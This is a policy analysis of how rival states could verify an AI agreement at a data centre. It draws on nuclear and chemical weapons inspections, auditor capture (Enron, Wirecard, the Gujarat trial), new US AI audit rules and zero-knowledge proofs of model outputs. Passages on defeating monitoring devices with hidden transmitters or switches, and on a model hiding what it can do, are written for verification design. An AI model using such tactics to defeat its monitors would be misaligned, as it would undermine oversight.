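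These rules made it harder to get experienced people and good intelligence. The US Department of Defense's *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC*, an undated briefing page, says that knowledgeable inspectors had left and that a smaller American presence might discourage the United States from sharing sensitive intelligence. It also objects that only one of UNMOVIC's top leaders was American, so it is hardly neutral. But about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by the time Blix presented his plan, and the new inspectors did well on the most important question. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons before the 2003 invasion, and the American-led Iraq Survey Group, later headed by Duelfer, found none afterwards.

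A multinational team makes it harder for one country to control the findings, but it also gives more countries a chance to place an informant. State B might want inspectors from ten countries to prevent bias, while State A might prefer three people from one country it trusts.

Many inspectorates let the host reject individual inspectors. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state can refuse a proposed inspector or withdraw its consent later. Iran withdrew its consent for some inspectors in September 2023, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it had removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. The chemical weapons treaty limits such disruption by requiring states to object early. Once a state receives notice of an inspection, it cannot reject anyone already on its accepted list. But a veto helps against spies only if the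 host knows who they are. Iraq, for example, would have had to know which of UNSCOM's technicians worked for American intelligence.

Managed access lets the host hide things that have nothing to do with the inspection. When one member of the chemical weapons treaty demands a surprise inspection of another, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. The host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is not a violation. These preparations take time, and a cover can hide a violation as easily as a legitimate secret. According to Blix's plan, inspections are much more credible and effective when the host has less warning.

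Inspectors also leave behind cameras and other instruments, with seals that show if anyone has opened them. The host wants to look inside for hidden antennas, but the inspectors cannot rely on an instrument the host has opened. To solve this, inspectors can bring several identical devices, let the host pick some at random to take apart, and install the others. This costs more, and it works only if the host's experts can recognise a hidden function. If Gellman's sources were right, Iraqi technicians repeatedly dismantled the relays and still missed the antennas.

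### Findings under pressure

Despite espionage and political pressure, the IAEA has continued to produce findings that governments can use, including some that its most powerful members disliked. In March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. The United States had cited the alleged deal in arguing for war.

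The IAEA's work on Iran shows what inspectors can still do with very little access. Before the 2025 attacks it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and it had verified 432.9 kg of this itself. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) also describes regular traffic, seen in commercial satellite images, at the entrance to the tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this material. But the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran still had or where it was, and it did not know the precise location of a new enrichment plant Iran had declared. It concluded that it could not rule out diversion, which was honest and gave the Board grounds to act but did not establish whether Iran was building a bomb.

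An AI inspectorate that lost access to a site would have less time than a nuclear one before its knowledge became useless. At full capacity, D could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. By November 2026, Iran had kept inspectors out of its bombed sites for 17 months. If State A kept inspectors out of D for that long, State B might still know how many chips had been there, but not which models they had trained.

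### Ideas and weights

Espionage is also a bigger danger for AI than for nuclear material. If an inspector memorised the layout of an enrichment plant, a rival would still have years of engineering to do. A new training method may take only a few sentences to describe, and a rival with enough chips could start testing it the next day. Secrecy agreements are hard to enforce because the rival can say that its own researchers had the same idea. An idea carried out in someone's memory also leaves no evidence like the antenna and taxi receipt that the GRU team left behind.

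Model weights are too large to memorise but easy to copy. No inspector could have carried 440.9 kg of enriched uranium out of Isfahan, and a later count would have revealed the loss. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves State A's weights unchanged, so a later count would not reveal the theft. If an inspectorate kept the weights at its headquarters, a break-in like the one the Dutch stopped in 2018 could expose the models of every state it inspected. Testing the weights inside D avoids this risk, but the inspectors then have to rely on machines that State A controls or bring in their own, which State A will suspect of hiding something like the relay antennas.

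State A could reduce the damage from espionage by limiting how fast the inspectors' equipment can send out data, though this would protect model weights much better than ideas that can be described briefly. At 1,000 bits a second, two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years to send, while a hundred-word description of a new training method would take about five seconds.

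## Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

An auditor can also mislead State B because it needs State A's business, even without spying or foreign pressure. In most audit markets, the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it. The firm may also buy other services from the auditor, such as tax advice, and it controls how much the auditor sees. Shareholders or regulators who rely on the report usually cannot judge the work behind it, since a careful audit and a careless one can produce the same clean opinion. Capture happens when the auditor starts to serve the firm instead of the report's readers.

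An auditor can be captured without being bribed, because a critical report can cost it future work. Suppose that work is worth F, and that a falsely favourable report would be exposed with probability p, costing the auditor L in fines, lawsuits and lost reputation. An auditor that cares only about money will write the false report whenever F > pL. If F is $5 million and L is $50 million, it will lie whenever the chance of exposure is below 10 percent. Selling the client other services raises F, and p stays low when readers cannot judge the audit.

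### Enron and Wirecard

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of accounting that hid its debts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron could therefore have halved what it paid Andersen without changing auditors. But $52 million was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had little reason to risk its reputation for one client. The partner in charge of the Enron audit had much more to lose if the client left. The person who decides how strict an audit is may bear most of F and only a small part of L.

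Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held Wirecard's money. EY eventually refused to approve the 2019 accounts, which helped expose the fraud. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and other "public-interest" clients for two years. An AI auditor would repeat EY's mistake if it took the number of chips in data centre D from State A's records and never asked the chip maker.

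After Enron, the US Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. In 39 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2024, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46 percent in 2023. The 2024 rate for the four largest firms was 20 percent. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better. A poorly supported opinion can also still be correct. Even so, the inspections found that trained professionals with legal duties often fell short.

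### The Gujarat trial

Auditors also make mistakes for other reasons, so none of this proves that dependence on the client causes bad audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the link in a randomised trial in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who were meant to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant there, cost about 40,000, so many auditors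 were probably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
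- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. The auditors had placed 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, to about 5 percent.

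In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported worse readings for plants that had not chosen or paid them, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the result. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

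The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The new system also did not stop plants from avoiding audits altogether, and about 30 percent of its plants filed no report each year.

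Auditing factory emissions is very different from auditing AI models, but there is similar evidence from finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

### Who chooses the AI auditors

American AI companies have begun to accept outside auditors through a national accord, state laws and their own pledges, but all of these arrangements still let the company choose its auditor.

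| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Who checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (2026) | The company | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer | The developer | The developer, by hiring another the next year | Nobody repeats the audit; the state gets a redacted report |
| California AB 1405 (registry by 2029) | The client | The client | The client; the state can also strike it off | A state agency can investigate alleged misconduct |
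| Embedded evaluators (company pledges) | The company | No general rule | The company, by ending access | No general rule |
| Gujarat trial, for comparison | Random draw | A central fund | Not the plant | Engineering colleges, for 20 percent of readings |

President Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board that receives their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Mondaq points out that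 it also doesn't set standards for auditors' independence or require their findings to be published.

On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (CNA, 2026). The companies gave themselves until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, so an auditor could start work a month before those standards exist. The board committee could give the auditor some protection from management if the committee could hire and dismiss the auditor, as audit committees at American listed companies do with financial auditors. The accord does not specify whether the committee has this power, and the committee's members would still be directors of the company.

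Illinois's AI safety law requires the largest developers to have their compliance with it audited every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the audit requirement as the law's biggest departure from the frontier AI laws of California and New York.

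The Illinois Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. The developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result, but it can pay a strict auditor in full and hire a more lenient one the next year. The developer also writes the safety framework it is audited against, although the act prescribes the topics the framework must cover. The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it can restrict note-taking, require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises, and redact secrets from the report before publishing it.

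California regulates the auditors instead. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell the audits that the new law covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register. The 2025 version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, covered only audits required by state law, and California's frontier AI law requires none. Under that definition, the scheme would not cover a developer's voluntary safety audit. Earlier versions also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The summary of the final act mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company right after giving it a favourable report.

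The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives an official estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day as a companion law on organisations that verify AI systems' compliance with state law, CIO Dive reported. Registration may keep out incompetent or dishonest auditors, although the auditors in Gujarat also had certificates.

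Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised, before the accord, to admit independent evaluators. Under pledges the companies made in September 2026, these evaluators would be embedded, meaning that they would be outsiders working inside the company. They could see more than visitors do and hear of problems sooner, but they would also spend their days among the people they assess, and the company could end their access. Some psychologists argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors did become more truthful when their incentives changed, but they spent only about three days a year at each plant.

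### Why a paid auditor might still be honest

An auditor can't sell reports that nobody believes. After the Enron scandal, clients deserted Andersen, a firm with about 85,000 staff, and within a year it had stopped auditing public companies. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice, and by the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, little of the firm was left. L can therefore be enormous, though the prospect of such a loss did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to matter more in markets with only a few large firms. They add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator.

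METR's unflattering reports on OpenAI give this defence some support, although METR was unpaid. But an evaluator that studies frontier models will need access to them again for its next project, so a company can reward or punish even an unpaid evaluator by granting or refusing access.

Legal liability and professional standards are weaker restraints for AI auditors than for accountants. Investors who lose money can sue a financial auditor, but it is less clear who could sue an AI auditor that missed a dangerous capability. In the Illinois Senate's text, the ban on misleading statements applies to developers. The text also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these grew out of financial accounting and offer little help in judging whether a model is hiding what it can do. Under the accord, the companies will meet to develop AI safety standards, so the firms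 under audit will help write the rules.

Company-paid auditors may be the only ones who get access, which is the practical case for using them. Mondaq accepts that an auditor chosen by the company can still do a meaningful review. Having the government choose the auditor brings other risks. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials distrusted the groups best suited to the work because of their supposed ideology, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". A government with such views might choose auditors for their politics, a domestic version of the pressure on international inspectors.

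Still, access is of little use if nobody believes the report. Gujarat's regulator thought the old audits were so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. A clean factory therefore gained little from an honest report. An honest State A would have the same problem if it hired its own auditor, so it has a reason to accept one it does not control.

### Bringing the Gujarat design to data centre D

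State A and State B could both pay into a fund, draw an auditor by lot from a list that both accept, and have a second team recheck some of the findings. But Gujarat's rechecks sampled from many small audits. If an auditor there falsified ten readings, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of a recheck, the chance that none would be rechecked is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If the second team rechecked only one report in five, an auditor that wrote one false report on D would escape 80 percent of the time. The second team would do better to visit after every audit and recheck a random 20 percent of the findings. A false report that needed ten false findings would then escape only about 11 percent of the time.

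These rechecks would let more people see State A's secrets, and they are harder to interpret than pollution readings. Two laboratories can measure the same pollutant in the same way, but METR and OpenAI traced different numbers of messages in the same transcripts, though neither was dishonest. If the states cut an auditor's pay whenever the second team disagreed, auditors would learn to give the answer they expected from the second team.

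The list of auditors might also be very short, since few organisations can examine a frontier model, and some of those may already work for State A's companies. A new team could need months to learn how D works. For complex work such as financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time, but a longer assignment gives the team more time to grow close to the people it audits.

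## Rival states inspecting each other without a neutral party

If State A and State B cannot agree on an auditor, they can inspect each other. State B's inspectors want to find any violation at data centre D, so State B need not fear that State A has captured them. State A worries that they will spy or exaggerate what they find. It can deter this because its own inspectors visit State B's data centres on the same terms. If State B abuses a visit, it risks losing access to State A's data centres or suffering the same treatment. Each state has to believe that the other wants the arrangement to continue, but not that the other is honest.

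### Missile bases and factory gates

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other without a neutral party under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared its missiles and their locations, and the other sent inspectors to check the declarations and watch the missiles being destroyed. Each could also make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

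Factories were harder to check. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and continued to assemble the permitted SS-25, which had a stage that looked much like one of the SS-20's. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and monitored its gate around the clock until 2001. Soviet inspectors, and later Russian ones, did the same in Magna, Utah, at a plant that had made motors for the banned Pershing II.

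The inspectors stayed out of the production halls and examined only vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. At Votkinsk the Americans also installed an X-ray machine to look inside the missile canisters. Soviet officials objected to how it would operate, and in March 1990 they took missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them.

Gate monitoring suits missiles because they are large and leave the factory by road or rail, whereas an AI model can leave a data center through a cable. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, which intercept data passing between AI chips, and sensors that record signs of activity such as power use. Monitoring would then take place inside the building, close to the secrets the inspected state wants to protect.

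New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each inspect the other up to 18 times a year, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts. Each missile had its own identification number, and the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about movements and other changes, so inspectors arrived with a current list. The inspectors named the base they would visit only after landing in the country, and the host then had an hour to freeze movements at the base. The inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design.

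Because the host could not predict the choice, a few visits could test a large declaration. Suppose one side had put extra warheads on 10 percent of its missiles. Ten random checks a year would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one, and three years of checks would raise that to 96 percent.

Surprise visits would work less well at a site where State A could stop a training run and delete its records within the hour. State B would need records that State A had committed to before the visit, or monitoring equipment that runs all the time.

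New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. Both sides then had to rely largely on their own intelligence, which left them less certain about each other's forces. The State Department told Congress in early 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024.

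New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Moscow says it received no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

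### A device that both sides can believe

Counting covered warheads takes little equipment. Checking that a sealed container holds weapons plutonium requires a radiation detector, whose raw readings could reveal how the host designs its weapons. If the inspector brings the detector, the host may suspect a hidden transmitter. If the host supplies it, the inspector may suspect a hidden switch that produces a pass. Arms control specialists call the inspector's problem authentication and the host's problem certification. After the detector measures something secret, its memory might hold the readings, so the host will not let the inspector take the detector away. The inspector can therefore never fully examine the device that gave the result.

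From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked in the Trilateral Initiative on a way for the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning its exact mass or composition, which were secret. Their solution was an information barrier. The detectors and a computer sit inside a shielded enclosure, and the inspector sees only lights showing whether the object passes. The computer checks whether plutonium is present, whether there is more than an agreed amount, and whether its mix of isotopes is typical of weapons. If someone opens the enclosure, the system shuts down. Russian scientists demonstrated a working system in 2009, but neither country ever put its material under this kind of inspection.

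Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons and has promised not to acquire any, so Britain could not share weapon secrets with it. The two countries therefore had to design their information barrier together using only information that both could see. In one exercise Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a weapon, and British inspectors checked a harmless radioactive source, cobalt-60, that stood in for the plutonium. The partners kept the electronics simple so that both could understand every part. They also proposed building several identical devices and choosing at random which to use and which to take apart. (A later zero-knowledge warhead test avoids collecting the secret readings at all.)

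If State A has tampered with one of n devices and State B picks one at random for destructive examination, State B has a 1/n chance of detecting the tampering. If State A tampers with one of ten new devices each quarter, the chance of detection is 10 percent per round, 34 percent after a year and 88 percent after five years. State A benefits only if State B picks the tampered device for use, which also has a 10 percent chance of happening each round. If State B takes apart nine devices and uses the tenth, State A's chance of success stays the same, but State B's chance of detecting the tampering rises from 10 to 90 percent. Random selection still depends on examiners who can recognise a hidden function, and it doesn't protect against a flaw in the shared design, which every copy would contain.

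At D, the same method would protect State B better than State A. Suppose D needs about 1,000 monitoring devices and State A would have to tamper with 100 of them to hide a large training run. If State B takes apart 50 at random, it has more than a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. But State B might need only one device with a hidden transmitter to steal a valuable secret. If State A also takes apart 50 at random, it has only a 5 percent chance of finding that device.

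State A should therefore also control what leaves the building, ideally allowing only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a training run exceeded a threshold. The states have to fix the threshold in advance. If State B could choose a new threshold for each question, ten answers would narrow the size of the run to about a thousandth of the original range.

Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the data from such devices on small "trusted clusters" of computers that both sides can physically guard. Harack and colleagues similarly propose a data centre that both sides have verified, together with special-purpose monitoring hardware in each country's own data centres. They think such a system could be possible within a few years if states make a serious effort. Nobody has yet built one for rival states, and Baker and colleagues warn that determined states could probably get around these technical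 checks until research on them advances much further.

### Compared with an international inspectorate

When State B does its own inspections, it doesn't have to trust an inspectorate to look hard enough. But if it announces a violation, other countries may reasonably suspect that it wants an excuse to leave the deal. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, no neutral body could settle the matter, and the treaty ended in 2019. Regular inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2001, so the accusation rested on intelligence that the United States could not fully publish. An inspectorate can also be wrong or under pressure, but its findings don't come from the state making the accusation.

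Two states can also start inspections faster than an international organisation can. American and Soviet inspections began in July 1988, less than seven months after the leaders signed the INF Treaty. The OPCW began inspecting in 1997, more than four years after countries began signing the chemical weapons treaty, though much of the delay came from waiting for enough countries to ratify it. For AI, developing the equipment would probably take longer than setting up the organisation. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to need relatively little preparation, so rivals could begin with those while engineers worked on the equipment.

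State B's own inspectors can use its national intelligence more fully. If a satellite image or an informant suggests that something is wrong at D, State B can send a team there without telling an international agency why. It can also look for an undeclared data centre E. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as a separate layer of verification that a state may be able to run alone, but one that is more adversarial than the other layers and harder for third parties to check. Because State B's intelligence service would help choose its inspectors' targets, State A would have more reason to suspect spying.

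### Unequal rivals, bad relations and everyone else

Mutual inspection works best when the two sides have similar amounts to hide and to lose. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*, China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. That gives China less reason to accept limits. In AI, a lagging state would learn more from the leader's data centres than the leader would learn in return. The leader might then demand tighter secrecy at its own sites, making the inspections less equal.

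Bad relations weaken the arrangement even before anyone walks out. State B will be tempted to abuse an inspection if its gain exceeds pL, where p is the chance that State A finds out and L is the value of the future inspections State B would lose. Suppose that each quarter's inspections are worth v to State B and that the agreement has a chance s of surviving each quarter. State B can then expect s/(1 − s) further quarters, so

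L = v × s/(1 − s).

L is worth 19 quarters of inspections when s is 95 percent, but only four when s is 80 percent. A state that expects the deal to collapse soon has little reason to behave well in the meantime.

Cooperation may end over a dispute unrelated to the matter under inspection. Direct talks between the American and Chinese militaries ended after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore them the next year, after the Biden administration had floated ideas in unofficial meetings between experts from the two countries. If State A shut inspectors out of D over such a dispute, the parties could treat the refusal itself as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest. State B would then not have to prove what happened at D during that time, but it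 would still have to decide how to respond.

The arrangement also becomes unwieldy as more states join. Two states need two inspection teams, one in each direction, but ten states inspecting each other need 90. Each state would have to admit nine foreign teams, all from possible rivals. States outside the agreement raise other problems. The INF Treaty did not bind China, which built many missiles of the banned types, and the Trump administration gave this as one reason for leaving the treaty. Russia now wants any future talks to take account of British and French nuclear weapons, as VietNamNet notes. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether State A and State B are keeping their promises or have agreed to overlook each other's violations.

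### The US-China AI dialogue

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but they have not announced any arrangement to inspect each other. After the two presidents met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American side prefers the term "super intelligence". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of verification or enforcement.

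In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar summary. Shared testing methods could help the two countries agree on a predicate later, but would not let either confirm which model the other had tested.

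After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise would be especially hard to verify because the evidence would be inside weapons and command systems. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed checks on AI in mobile weapons, but are more hopeful about checks on data centres.

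Even the incident channel depends on each side reporting honestly. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. If China reported nothing for a year, the United States could not tell from the channel alone whether any incidents had occurred.

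Such a channel can still be a step towards inspections. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 eventually led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The two governments agreed to create the centers in 1987 and later used them to send the notifications for the INF Treaty and New START.

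## How a zero-knowledge proof of a model's computation works, and what it still assumes

State A and State B can check some claims without inspecting each other. For example, State A could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its committed weights produced all 1,000 of its test answers. This has been possible in theory since the 1980s, but working systems for large models are recent because a language model performs so many calculations and rounds so many of them.

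*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves that replies came from Qwen2.5-32B, an openly published model with about 32 billion parameters. Solberg compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve, which handles Llama 4 Maverick. That model has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The two systems follow similar steps.

The prover first fixes the weights. Sable does this with a commitment made for spot checks, because with an ordinary hash of the file, every later proof would have to include the hashing of all the weights. It treats a column of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates the polynomial's value at twice as many points as there are coefficients. It hashes these values in small groups, then hashes the hashes together until only a short fingerprint remains. Two different polynomials of this size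 agree at fewer than half of the points, so a few dozen random checks would almost certainly expose the change if State A swapped the weights. Sable makes 153 checks.

### Exact integers

AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A chip may add the same numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once. The differences are tiny, but a model writes its reply one token at a time, and one different token can change everything after it. The same weights can therefore give different replies to the same prompt, so "these weights produced this reply" is not yet a usable predicate.

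Solberg removes the ambiguity by defining an integer version of the model. Its weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, and every rounding step has exactly one permitted result. If two tokens tie for the highest score, the model takes the one that comes first in its vocabulary.

This precision reduces accuracy somewhat. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top-ranked next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3 percent higher. Solberg traces about a third of that increase to one part of the model where he stores numbers in 8 bits. The loss looks smaller on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, where integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. FlashProve's integer model differs from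 its 16-bit original at 6.8 percent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another.

A proof about the integer version does not cover the original. If State A tests the integer version and deploys the original, the deployed model might comply with a dangerous request that the tested one refused. State A would have to deploy the integer version it tested, or the two states would have to agree on how much difference between the versions to tolerate.

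### Equations with limits

The prover records the numbers the model calculates along the way and shows that they satisfy a set of equations. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that any computation can be rewritten as additions and multiplications in a number system that wraps around at a large prime p, as hours do on a clock. Sable's p is about 2.1 billion. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the record for Qwen2.5-32B contains about 600 billion numbers.

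Wrapping around makes the arithmetic fast but could let a dishonest prover pass off wrong results. If p were 101, then 10 × 11 would equal 9, because 110 is 101 + 9, and the prover could claim that the product is 9. Sable therefore limits the size of every number so that neither side of an equation can reach p. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit weights and inputs, for example, stays below about a quarter of p.

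Rounding also becomes an equation. To show that 50/8 rounds to 6, the prover can write

50 + 4 = 6 × 8 + 6.

Adding 4, half of 8, makes halves round up. The remainder must be between 0 and 7, because otherwise the prover could write 54 = 5 × 8 + 14 and claim that the answer is 5.

### Checking at random points

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner pair of brackets is a row, and suppose the prover claims that their product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. State B can check this without multiplying A by B. It picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies B by it to get (17, 23). Multiplying A by this gives (63, 143), and multiplying C by r also gives (63, 143). If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, multiplying C by r would have given (63, 145) and the check would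 have failed.

A prover that knows r in advance can still cheat. Changing 43 to 45 and 50 to 49 also gives 143, because the two errors cancel. State B must therefore choose r from a very large range, after the prover has committed to C. If each entry of r is a random number below p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion.

The check saves more computation as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two matrices with 5,120 rows and columns, the width of Qwen2.5-32B, takes about 134 billion multiplications by the ordinary method, while the check takes about 79 million. But State B needs the whole matrix B to run the check, and in a real model that matrix would contain State A's weights.

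The sumcheck protocol avoids this by reducing a claim about a long sum to a claim about one random point. The 50 in the corner of C is a short sum, 3 × 6 + 4 × 8. Let k be 0 for its first term and 1 for its second. The numbers 3 and 4 then lie on the line 3 + k, and 6 and 8 lie on the line 6 + 2k, so the terms are the values at 0 and 1 of

(3 + k)(6 + 2k) = 18 + 12k + 2k².

The prover sends the polynomial on the right. State B checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 18 and 32, add up to 50. It then picks a random k, say 5, where the polynomial equals 128. The prover opens its commitments to show that the two lines equal 8 and 16 at that point, and since 8 × 16 is 128, State B accepts.

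To claim 51 instead, the prover would have to send a different polynomial, such as 18 + 13k + 2k². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 51, but at k = 5 it equals 133, which doesn't match 8 × 16. Two different quadratic polynomials can agree at no more than two points, so checking at a random k almost always detects the false one.

Longer sums need more variables. With n variables there are 2^n terms, and the protocol takes n rounds. In each round the prover sends a polynomial in one variable, and State B checks it against the current claim and replaces that variable with a random number. If the polynomials have degree at most d, and |F| is the number of values that State B can draw from, a false claim survives with a probability of at most

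nd / |F|.

A sum of 5,120 terms needs 13 variables, because 2^12 is only 4,096. The degree is 2, so a cheating prover's chance of success is at most 26/|F|. Drawing from the numbers below p would make this bound about 1 in 80 million, which is too high if the prover can try repeatedly. Sable draws from about 2^124 values instead, which lowers the bound to about 2^−119.

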